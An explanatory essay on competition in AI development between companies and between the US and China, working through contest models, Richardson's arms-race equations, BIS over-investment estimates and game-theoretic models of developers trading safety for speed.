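# Competition between companies and between states in AI development: how rivals' moves affect investment and risk-taking

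## What an AI race is, for companies and for states

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up AI development because they expect to lose something if a rival gets ahead. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors, while states compete for wealth and military strength. For example, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers rushed to release a chatbot within months because they feared losing ground in search.

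Companies can make fast progress without racing each other. Two companies may release stronger models in the same month because both have just received the same new generation of chips, and each would have done so even if the other did not exist. A company can also speed up in response to a rival without becoming less careful, for example by hiring more engineers and testing as thoroughly as before. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether a rival's move changes an actor's pace, whether it changes how careful the actor is, and whether something other than rivalry explains the change.

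### The main actors and the gaps between them

The two leading states at the end of 2026 are the United States and China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed.

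Models from the three leading American companies score close together. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into a single index. In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026), a Chinese entrepreneur's essay on why American models have pulled ahead again.

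Gaps between models on a second index, from the research group Epoch AI, can be roughly converted into months. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the best Anthropic and OpenAI models 169 points and Google's best 166. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a three-point gap equals about two and a half months. The true figure could be smaller, because when Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models in early 2026, an average gap of 8 points corresponded to only four months, not the seven implied by the 14-point rate.

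Estimates of the distance between American and Chinese models vary more, and much of the variation comes from using different measures. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026. That same spring, Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity, with a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and the gap between the top model and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points to 12, then reached 18 by December.

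For difficult work, the newer tests probably deserve more weight. About 60% of the score now comes from private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train their models on. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best October result of any model on one of the nine tests, which covers work in a computer terminal. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the overall gap, though there are hints in the late-2026 scores that it may be growing.

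### Reaction functions and the security dilemma

Economists use a reaction function to describe how one actor responds to another. It gives the actor's best level of investment for each level its rival might choose. Suppose a company does best by spending $8 billion when its rival spends $10 billion, and $14 billion when the rival spends $20 billion. If R(y) is the company's best level of spending when its rival spends y, both in billions of dollars, then R(10) = 8 and R(20) = 14.

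This function slopes upward, so the two companies' investments are strategic complements, meaning that when one invests more, the other's best response is to invest more too. With strategic substitutes, the function slopes downward, and the best response is to invest less. If the rival's $20 billion put the prize out of reach, for example, the company might do better to cut its own budget to $5 billion and sell something else. People who talk about an AI race usually assume the upward slope, though a rival's large budget can just as well lead a company to give up.

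In a security dilemma, a term from the study of international relations, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. For example, if one government builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own computer networks, officials abroad may notice that the system could also find weaknesses in theirs, and fund a similar one.

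### Five premises

Arms-race reasoning is the argument that one must accelerate because a rival will press on regardless and its lead would be costly. It has five premises:

1. There is a large prize for leading.
2. The rival is trying to win it.
3. The rival's lead would be bad for us.
4. Our slowing down would not slow the rival.
5. Moving faster improves our position by more than it raises our risk.

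The argument needs all five, and each is a claim that someone can check.

The size of the prize depends on how long a lead lasts and on how much of the benefit followers still get, which can be a lot. The electronics maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models only in 2025, and Gul reports that within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models. Every model at the frontier was American at the time, so Xiaomi's success is evidence against a winner-takes-all market, at least among buyers who can switch easily. A far more capable future system might still bring its owner a different kind of prize.

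A rival's spending can indicate what it is trying to win. Gul contrasts American attempts at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, with a Chinese emphasis on practical applications, though analysts dispute whether the two countries are racing for the same thing. Acting on the belief that a rival is racing may also have made it true, if the rival began its programme in response to ours.

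Some of the harm people fear from a rival's lead could happen no matter who leads. According to Mantell and Stewart, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity in October. Yet in a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, unaided, for about $1,000 each. Staying ahead of the developer of such a model would not remove that danger, though a lead may help defenders who use the months to repair software before the trailing developer's model arrives.

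A more direct objection to the premise that our slowing would not slow the rival is that some of the rival's progress may depend on ours. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If the American part is large, a slowdown by US companies would slow Chinese ones as well, though the homegrown part would keep closing the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think the question should be how large the gap would become if US companies slowed, rather than how far behind China is today. 祁 also thinks borrowing is a real part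 of China's catch-up, and expects American efforts to restrict it to make Chinese developers rely more on their own methods and computing power.

The last premise is a comparison, and a little algebra shows what it involves. Suppose that moving faster raises the chance of leading by Δq and the chance of a disaster by Δr. Let V be the value of leading rather than trailing, and L the loss from a disaster. Leaving aside the cost of the extra spending, the premise holds when

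Δq × V > Δr × L.

If acceleration adds ten percentage points to the chance of leading and one point to the chance of disaster, accelerating is worthwhile as long as the disaster is less than ten times as bad as leading is good. The result depends heavily on whose losses are included in L. A company whose accident would mostly harm strangers bears only part of the loss, so its managers can find the inequality satisfied when the public would not.

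### How companies and states differ

Companies compete mainly for profit, and several can profit at once in a growing market. States compete largely for security, which is harder to share because one military's advantage is another's weakness. A company that loses goes bankrupt or sells itself to a competitor. Its investors lose their money, but its engineers find other jobs and its models may stay in use under a new owner. A state that loses continues to exist but is subordinate to the winner, which gives governments reason to accept more risk to avoid defeat. But a company can run out of cash within a year or two, while a state can trail a rival for decades, so it is not obvious which is under more pressure in any given year.

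A court can enforce a contract between two companies, and a legislature can require every AI developer in the country to run the same safety tests, so that running them doesn't put any developer behind its domestic competitors. States have no such authority over them, and a treaty lasts only as long as its members think it is worth keeping.

States have more legal freedom than companies to make deals with their rivals. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a judge could see a pact to delay the next generation of models as that kind of agreement. Sharing safety research or adopting common testing standards carries less legal risk, and any one company may lawfully slow down by itself. Governments can sign almost any arms-control treaty they like, but they have difficulty ensuring that all parties comply.

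That depends partly on what each side can observe. A company can buy access to a competitor's model on the day of its release and test it. It can also read the spending figures that listed companies publish every quarter, but it cannot see models still in training. Governments can test commercial models too. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. The first evaluations of a model can rest on little data. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI estimated its overall hacking ability from a single test of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide.

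Governments can also assess rivals by their hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, although smuggling makes such counts less certain. Military and intelligence programmes are harder to assess. Satellite images can reveal a missile silo, but not what the computers in a data centre are training. Officials who cannot see a rival's programme have reason to plan for the worst, and their precautions may alarm the other side.

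### How the two rivalries are joined

The US and Chinese governments rely on private companies to train the leading models, so a product launch can be taken for a move by a state. Kimi K3 came from a Chinese start-up, and it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see on a screen. The Axios article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as a national event that unsettled American policymakers who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead.

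Companies make use of the connection too. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, citing Chinese competition in support of both requests. Such warnings can be accurate, but the company giving them gains if officials believe them, which is a good reason to check their premises against evidence from other sources. Government and industry also work closely day to day. CAISI both evaluates Chinese models for the government and serves as the American industry's main government contact for testing.

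The one advantage companies have over states is that an authority can bind them all, but rivalry between states weakens it. Congress could slow every American developer at once, though fear of China is a constant argument against doing so. tilmanr and Schaeffer want US companies to practise pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match, even if no agreement with China is possible. They think whether pacing is safe depends on how quickly Chinese developers could catch up in the meantime.

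An agreement between the two governments would face a further difficulty, because China has many developers competing with one another. Gul describes this competition as being as fierce as their competition with foreign companies. Moonshot's managers, for example, may feel more pressure from Alibaba than from OpenAI. To keep a promise to slow down, the Chinese government would have to restrain dozens of companies, while the US government would mainly have to restrain three.

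## Models of how a rival's spending changes one's own

As a rival spends more, a company can respond by raising its own spending at first, then cutting it once the rival spends a lot. A simple economic model of a contest produces a reaction function with this shape, and its algebra is short enough to work through in full.

### A contest between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits from running the dominant AI assistant. One spends x, the other spends y, and the loser gets nothing back. In a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a paper on AI companies, follows Tullock in dividing profits among competitors. The first company's expected profit is

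V × x/(x + y) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the expected prize by V × y/(x + y)² dollars. The company should keep spending until that amount falls to one dollar, and solving for x gives its reaction function:

x = √(V × y) − y.

With a prize of 100, the formula gives these best responses:

| Rival's spending | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
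| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When the rival raises its spending from 9 to 25, the company does best to raise its own from 21 to 25. If the rival goes on to 64, the company should cut back to 16. The turning point comes when the rival's spending reaches a quarter of the prize, V/4. Until then, the rival is threatening a win that the company could otherwise have had cheaply, so the win is worth spending more to defend. Above V/4, the rival's budget is so large that an extra dollar from the company hardly changes the odds.

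In equilibrium, both companies spend 25. Together they spend half the prize of 100, and each expects a profit of 25. If both spent 1 instead, each would still have an even chance of winning and expect a profit of 49. But that agreement would be hard to keep, because a company whose rival spends 1 can raise its expected profit to 81 by spending 9.

This equilibrium is at the top of the best-response curve, where the curve is flat. If one company raises its spending from 25 to 26, the other's best response falls only from 25 to 24.99. Two evenly matched companies may therefore hardly react to each other's budgets, even though competition is the only reason they spend anything. A researcher who found no reaction in their accounts could not rule out competition.

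Two companies' spending can also rise together mainly because the prize has grown, which an observer could mistake for a reaction to each other. Suppose good news about AI doubles the prize from 100 to 200, and both companies double their spending from 25 to 50. Each would have raised its spending to 45.7 even if its rival had stayed at 25, so only the last 4.3 is a response to the rival.

The companies may also value the prize differently. If winning is worth 100 to one company and 50 to the other, perhaps because the first has more customers to sell to, they spend about 22 and 11. The stronger company is then on the rising part of its curve, so it would spend more if the weaker one did. The weaker company is on the falling part of its curve and would spend less if the stronger one spent more.

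With n equal players, each spends V(n − 1)/n², so total spending is

V(n − 1)/n.

For a prize of 100, two players spend 50 in total, three spend 67 and ten spend 90. Each player's spending falls as the field grows, from 25 to 22 to 9. A new competitor can therefore raise the industry's total spending even though every existing company spends less.

### Races that unfold over time

The players in this contest all choose their budgets at once, and letting one move first can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose again that two companies value the prize at 100 and 50. If the stronger one can commit its money before the other decides, its best choice is to spend 50, more than twice what it would spend otherwise. The weaker company's best response is then to spend nothing. Economists call this preemption, which means investing early to take a position before a rival can. Here it raises total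 spending from 33 to 50, all of it by the stronger company.

Economists have studied longer races mostly through patents, where the first company to make a discovery gets the exclusive right to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this work to models by Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980). All of these models are used to study how the number of competitors affects the speed of research, and each assumes that a company chooses only once how much to invest.

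Whether more rivals make a company invest more or less depends on when it pays for its research. In Loury's model, the company pays the whole cost at the start. More rivals reduce its chance of getting the money back, so each company invests less, although the discovery probably comes sooner because more companies are looking for it. In Lee and Wilde's model, the company pays month by month until somebody succeeds, and more rivals make each company invest more. This is because a fast rival leaves less time to win at a slow pace and limits how many months of high spending the company has to pay for.

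For an AI company, a data centre is mostly an upfront cost, while researchers' salaries and rented computing power are running costs that it can stop paying. A new competitor might therefore make the company more cautious about building data centres and more eager to hire.

In later models, companies can see each other's progress and respond to it. Drew Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987) used such models to study when the follower gives up and when it overtakes the leader. Suppose the prize is $10 billion and each company needs five months of work at $1 billion a month, but one started a month earlier. If progress is certain and both can see it, the leader will finish first whatever the follower does. The follower should quit and save its money, and the leader can then slow down. Even a small head start can therefore be decisive, which gives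 companies a strong reason to spend heavily at the beginning.

Luck and secrecy both weaken this result. A follower that might have a breakthrough, or that can make progress before the leader notices, still has some chance of overtaking the leader, so it has a reason to continue. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, where progress is uncertain, companies try hardest when they are level. As a gap opens, both reduce their effort, but the leader still works harder than the follower.

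The leading American companies are close enough that these models predict intense effort from all of them. The models are less able to explain China, whose developers have trailed for years without giving up. One explanation is that catching up costs less than leading, since followers can learn from the leader's models. Another is that the competition has no single winner, and a company can make money in second or fifth place.

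Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2005) studied the same forces across whole industries, using data on British companies. They found that innovation first rises as competition gets tougher and then falls, forming an inverted U. Where companies are evenly matched, tougher competition cuts the profits from staying level, so they innovate to pull ahead. But if an industry has a clear leader, tougher competition reduces what a laggard could earn by catching up, so the laggard innovates less. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader, and the second effect outweighs the first.

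AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) applies this curve to the United States and China, and attributes the fall in AI prices during 2025 to their evenly matched contest. The comparison is loose because Aghion and co-authors measured competition by companies' profit margins, which countries do not have. China's lag also makes it doubtful that the two are evenly matched. The idea that close rivals push each other hardest may still hold for states, but the British data are not evidence that it does.

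### Richardson's equations for states

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, described arms races in a different way. His equations have no prize in them. Each state adds to its arms because the other has arms and because it has ambitions or complaints of its own, and it holds back because arms are expensive. If x and y are the two states' levels of armament, they change at the rates

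dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The numbers k and l measure each state's reactivity, which is how strongly it responds to the other's arms. The numbers a and b represent the burden of the first and second state's own arms, respectively. The terms g and h represent grievance, which Richardson used to mean any motive to arm that would remain even if the other state had no arms.

Suppose the two states are identical, with a burden of 1 and a grievance of 10. Armament stops growing when x = kx + 10, which gives

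x = 10/(1 − k).

Suppose each of two states spends 10 plus its reactivity times the other's spending. With a reactivity of 0.5, each state's spending settles at 20, and with 0.9 it settles at 100. At 1 or above, it never settles. If both start from zero and adjust once a year, a reactivity of 0.5 produces spending of 10, 15, 17.5 and so on towards 20. A reactivity of 1.2 produces 10, 22, 36 and 54, with each increase larger than the last.

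States that did not react to each other would each settle at 10. Rivalry therefore accounts for half of all arms when reactivity is 0.5 and nine-tenths when it is 0.9. A small error in estimating reactivity can cause a large error in the forecast. An analyst who estimated it at 0.8 when it was really 0.9 would expect each state to settle at 50, half the true level.

Two states' spending can settle even if one reacts strongly to the other, as long as the product of their burdens, a × b, is larger than the product of their reactivities, k × l. If both burdens are 1 and both grievances are 10, a state with a reactivity of 1.5 will settle at 100 and a rival with a reactivity of 0.5 will settle at 60. If both had a reactivity of 1.5, their spending would never stop rising.

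For AI, the burden might include the cost of chips and electricity, and grievance would cover everything a government wants from AI regardless of its rivals, such as faster economic growth or better hospitals. A government with a large grievance term would have a large AI programme even if no other country had one, so it is hard to tell from a programme's size how much of it is due to rivalry.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Later researchers tested the equations against real military budgets.

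### How the two kinds of model differ

In the contest model, a player weighs each dollar against a prize, so it never spends more than the prize is worth and gives up if its rival gets too far ahead. In Richardson's equations, states respond to each other's arms without this calculation. They have no option to give up, and if they react strongly enough to each other, their arms grow without limit.

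The models also disagree about the fourth premise of arms-race reasoning, which concerns what happens when one side slows down. In Richardson's equations, a cut by one state always leads the other to arm less than it would have. The most reactive rivals build up the most against each other, and they also respond most to restraint. With a reactivity of 0.9, if one state held its arms at 50 instead of 100, its rival would settle at 55. With a reactivity of 0.5, if one state halved its arms from 20 to 10, its rival would go only from 20 to 15.

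In the contest, a rival's response to a spending cut depends on whether the company making the cut was ahead. If two companies each spend 25 and one cuts to 9, the other cuts only to 21, which is close to the arms-race assumption that a rival will press on regardless. A cut by a dominant company can lead its rival to spend more. If a company spending 64 against a rival's 16 cuts to 25, the rival raises its budget to 25, because winning has become realistic again.

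The contest model is a reasonable starting point for companies, and Richardson's equations are a reasonable starting point for states, but the match is imperfect. A government that believes the first country to build a very advanced AI will gain a permanent military advantage is competing for a prize, and it could decide the race is lost. A company's managers might match a rival's budget because investors expect them to, without working out what leading is worth.

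A company might also do best by spending as much as it can raise. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, studies what happens when each extra point of skill raises earnings by a constant percentage. If a point adds 5%, it is worth $0.5 billion to a company with $10 billion in revenue and $5 billion to one with $100 billion. Unless the cost of further points rises just as quickly, the company should keep investing until nobody will lend it more. Its budget then depends mainly on how much it can borrow, and little on what its rival spends. Kuhle models people paying for education and extends the result to chatbots by analogy, so whether it applies to AI companies depends on whether revenue from better models grows this way.

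### The BIS model of the AI investment boom

In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published a contest model in which borrowing has a large role. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) describes companies competing for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Companies that commit capital early gain a head start. Their investment can also increase the sector's revenue, whereas the prize in Tullock's contest is fixed.

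The companies over-invest because each counts revenue taken from a rival as a gain. Suppose a new data centre would bring its owner $10 billion in revenue, of which $6 billion would otherwise have gone to competitors. If the data centre costs $8 billion, building it is profitable for the owner, but the industry spends $8 billion to gain $4 billion. The owner's competitors face the same choice and also build.

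To estimate the size of this effect, Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. If demand is less elastic, so that a price cut attracts fewer extra sales, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

Demand determines how much of a company's extra revenue is new to the industry rather than taken from rivals. Suppose the industry doubles its computing capacity. If prices must fall by 20% to sell the extra capacity, industry revenue rises by 60%, and much of what each company gains is new business. If prices must halve, industry revenue does not rise, and a company can gain only what another loses, but each still has an incentive to expand.

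#### Debt and circular financing

Debt lets companies invest more money sooner, but it makes a revenue shortfall more damaging. Suppose a company builds $100 billion of data centres with $20 billion of its own money and $80 billion of loans. If revenue falls short and it cannot pay its lenders, it has to sell the data centres. AI hardware is specialised, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which are probably short of money for the same reason. If the data centres sell for $50 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $30 billion. The low price also reduces the value of similar equipment that other companies have offered as security for their own loans. A company without debt could keep its machines running and wait for demand to recover.

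In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, losses from fire sales grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts. The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely, and the boom can last only if AI proves very productive. Six months earlier, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, although it found that companies would have to rely less on their own cash and more on debt.

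Circular financing also links companies. A chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy chips or computing power from it over several years. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia committed to investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's processors. The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledging that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". The report also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such arrangements could make up as much as 15% of Nvidia's expected revenue by 2027.

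These deals let a developer build sooner than its own revenue would allow, but they can also expose the supplier to two losses at once. If the developer's sales disappoint, it cuts its orders and the supplier's stake in it loses value. Rungcharoenkitkul examined these ties as a network and found that one company's failure could spread to others, especially where a few companies hold most of the connections.

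The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to compare two scenarios, with total capital spending from 2025 to 2030 ranging from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. In one, AI earns all the revenue the companies expect. In the other, AI's productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing deals collapse. The sector's net surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and it can turn negative in adverse scenarios.

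#### What the estimate depends on

The BIS figures show how much companies would over-invest if they behaved as the model assumes, but they do not test whether companies behave that way. *Progress and peril* (2026), the BIS chapter, calibrates its two scenarios using AI deals and earlier technology booms. A company could make a large deal because it is competing with rivals, or because it expects enormous demand and would build as much without them. The chapter says only that a belief in a few eventual winners may partly drive the investment. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as accepting that potential demand is vast and could justify a substantial expansion.

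A similar problem arises in models of AI races where speed reduces safety, since a company may hurry for reasons other than winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the contest from the effects of impatience for profits and of a danger all companies share.

The number of winners also affects spending. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis in which a contest can have several prizes. In their formula, three equal companies spend 67 in total when competing for one prize of 100, but about 42 when competing for two prizes of 50. If many companies can make money from AI, as Xiaomi's quick success suggests, the pressure to over-invest is weaker than in a market that two or three will dominate.

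Some of the apparent waste may also be a payment from one company to another. When chips are scarce, companies bidding against each other mostly raise the price, and the extra money becomes profit for chip makers. The buyers still take on more debt, but society does not use more silicon or labour. Losses would also be smaller if other industries could use the data centres after a bust.

The most important omission may be the benefit to people who use AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies build computing capacity at $1 billion a unit, and that the price they can charge per unit, in billions, is 9 minus the total number of units. Each company's best choice is to build two units, for a total of six. Their combined profit would be highest at four units, so by that measure they over-invest by half. But buyers gain from the lower price, and the total that maximizes buyers' gains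 plus profits is eight units, so by this broader measure the companies build too little.

The bank measures net surplus as revenue minus spending and debt payments, which leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. The investor's revenue also excludes what other companies gain by copying its discoveries for free. The larger these benefits are, the higher the efficient level of investment and the smaller the excess investment. If the benefits are large enough, there is no excess.

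*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches that opposite conclusion from data on AI models' market shares and prices. It estimates that a planner acting for society would value a small improvement in a model's capability 17% more than the company making it does. That implies that companies invest too little, even though the paper finds fierce competition. If a typical leading developer stopped releasing models, it would lose market share at a rate that would leave it with about an eighth of its original share if sustained for a year.

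Both results can be right, because companies could be spending too little on improving their models and still be borrowing too much to build data centres. The 17% figure holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the extra spending that one company's improvement provokes from the others. It also concerns a small improvement in capability, while the BIS estimate concerns total capital and the debt behind it.

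## Models in which moving faster means taking more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which hurrying can cause a disaster, whereas a company that overspends in Tullock's contest loses only money. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins.

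The risk of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is. If the winner has chosen a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards each other. At an enmity of 0 they do not mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

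If the teams know each other's skill, then in equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the leader's care equals its lead in skill divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, for example, the leader's care is 0.6. The second team could win by choosing care just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success that it values at 0.5, which also has an expected value of 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead were only 0.1, with the same enmity, the leader's care would fall to 0.2 and the risk of disaster would be 80%.

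### Rivals, enmity and information

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster when every level of skill from 0 to 2 is equally likely:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

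Greater enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. The effect of extra teams is clearest when nobody knows any team's skill. A team that takes less care then improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But taking less care endangers its own project only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so a team risks less by cutting corners when it has more rivals.

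As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill. The weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With skill ranging from 0 to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when they know more about skill. A team that knows nothing about skill, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so do two teams that learn they are almost level. However, knowing every team's skill can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

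*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) changed this result by adding luck. In its model of two states, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A number called decisiveness determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that leads by 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning, and at 6 it has a 95% chance.

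The race is usually safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because a state gains less by cutting corners. Luck also affects how states respond to learning about each other's progress. They may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only if small leads decide the race. In the case they plot, openness is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness, or how strongly a lead determines the winner, is above about 6, and safer when it is lower.

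They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when nobody is sure what will work. Today's frontier models mostly refine earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness. But if the first very advanced AI needs a new idea, luck would matter more, and sharing information about progress would be less dangerous.

They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state gets less benefit from its own care, because its rival's carelessness can still ruin both. If enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability, each takes half as much care when both states' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count. The exception is a race so safe that the states would choose full care anyway.

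### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

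If the number of companies in the model is below a critical market size, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Above that size, companies still race even though they expect a net loss.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it safely, every company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Building AGI first then has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. If a rival builds it first with the same risk, the company's expected value is −60. A company that could stop everyone from building AGI would do so, because 0 is better than −20. But if it can affect only who builds AGI, it is better off trying to win, because −20 is better than −60. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda gives this as the reason companies would keep racing.

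Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, companies use the extra resources to be safer as well as faster, and the risk of catastrophe falls, but above that size the risk rises.

A likely explanation is that speeding up saves less time when AGI is closer. Suppose a company can cut the remaining time to AGI by a tenth if it moves some staff from safety to speed. That saves a year if AGI is ten years away, but only about ten weeks if it is two years away. Well-funded companies expect AGI soon, so the move changes their waiting time very little. If they expect to gain from AGI, they have less reason to hurry and can put more effort into safety. If they expect to lose from it, they have less reason to go slowly, because the main benefit of doing so was delay, and going slowly now delays AGI less.

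The paper therefore suggests that a government might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support them than to restrict everyone's computing power. In its model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, which contradicts the premise that our slowing down would not slow the rival.

Competition can speed up or delay the deployment of a risky technology. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to moving first can make companies deploy AI too early, especially if their systems are similar. But a company may also wait to learn from a rival's experience for free, in which case too few companies enter the market.

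### A race against a moving safety threshold

In Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors' model, companies choose their speed once. Fudenberg and Koh, prompted by AI executives' calls in September 2026 for slower development, model two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible).

Safety research and public institutions can cope with AI up to some level of capability, called the safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If the more advanced company goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. If that company pauses, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with its existing AI.

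In the model, developing at full speed raises a company's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both companies do so, each one's profit grows at α − β. Development has no direct cost, so the only reasons to slow down are the danger and the effect on the rival's behaviour.

#### When pacing pays both companies

Suppose α is 0.5 a year and β is 0.3, so profits grow at 0.2 a year when both companies race. Suppose also that safety advances at half the companies' top speed, so g is 0.5. If both companies keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only 0.1 a year, but there is no danger.

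In the simplest version of the model, the disaster rate is a constant λ, however far the leader is above the threshold. The risk of losing everything lowers the value of future profits just as slower growth would, so racing gives an effective growth rate of 0.2 − λ, compared with 0.1 for pacing. Both companies are therefore better off pacing together when λ exceeds 0.1 a year.

The values below are in years of current profit, with future profits discounted at 0.3 a year. The last column shows which of two strategies, always racing or pacing, can be an equilibrium.

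| Disaster rate per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

Companies can race in this model even if a disaster is likely. At a disaster rate of 0.09 a year, the chance of one within ten years is 59%, but growth still makes racing more profitable than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as a cost of disaster. If the companies also cared about harm to other people, they would start pacing at a lower disaster rate.

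#### Why racing can survive

At a disaster rate of 0.15, both companies would be better off if both paced, but a company that slows down alone may not benefit. If the two are level and one always races, the other loses profit by slowing down and does not reduce the danger, because the racing company still goes above the threshold.

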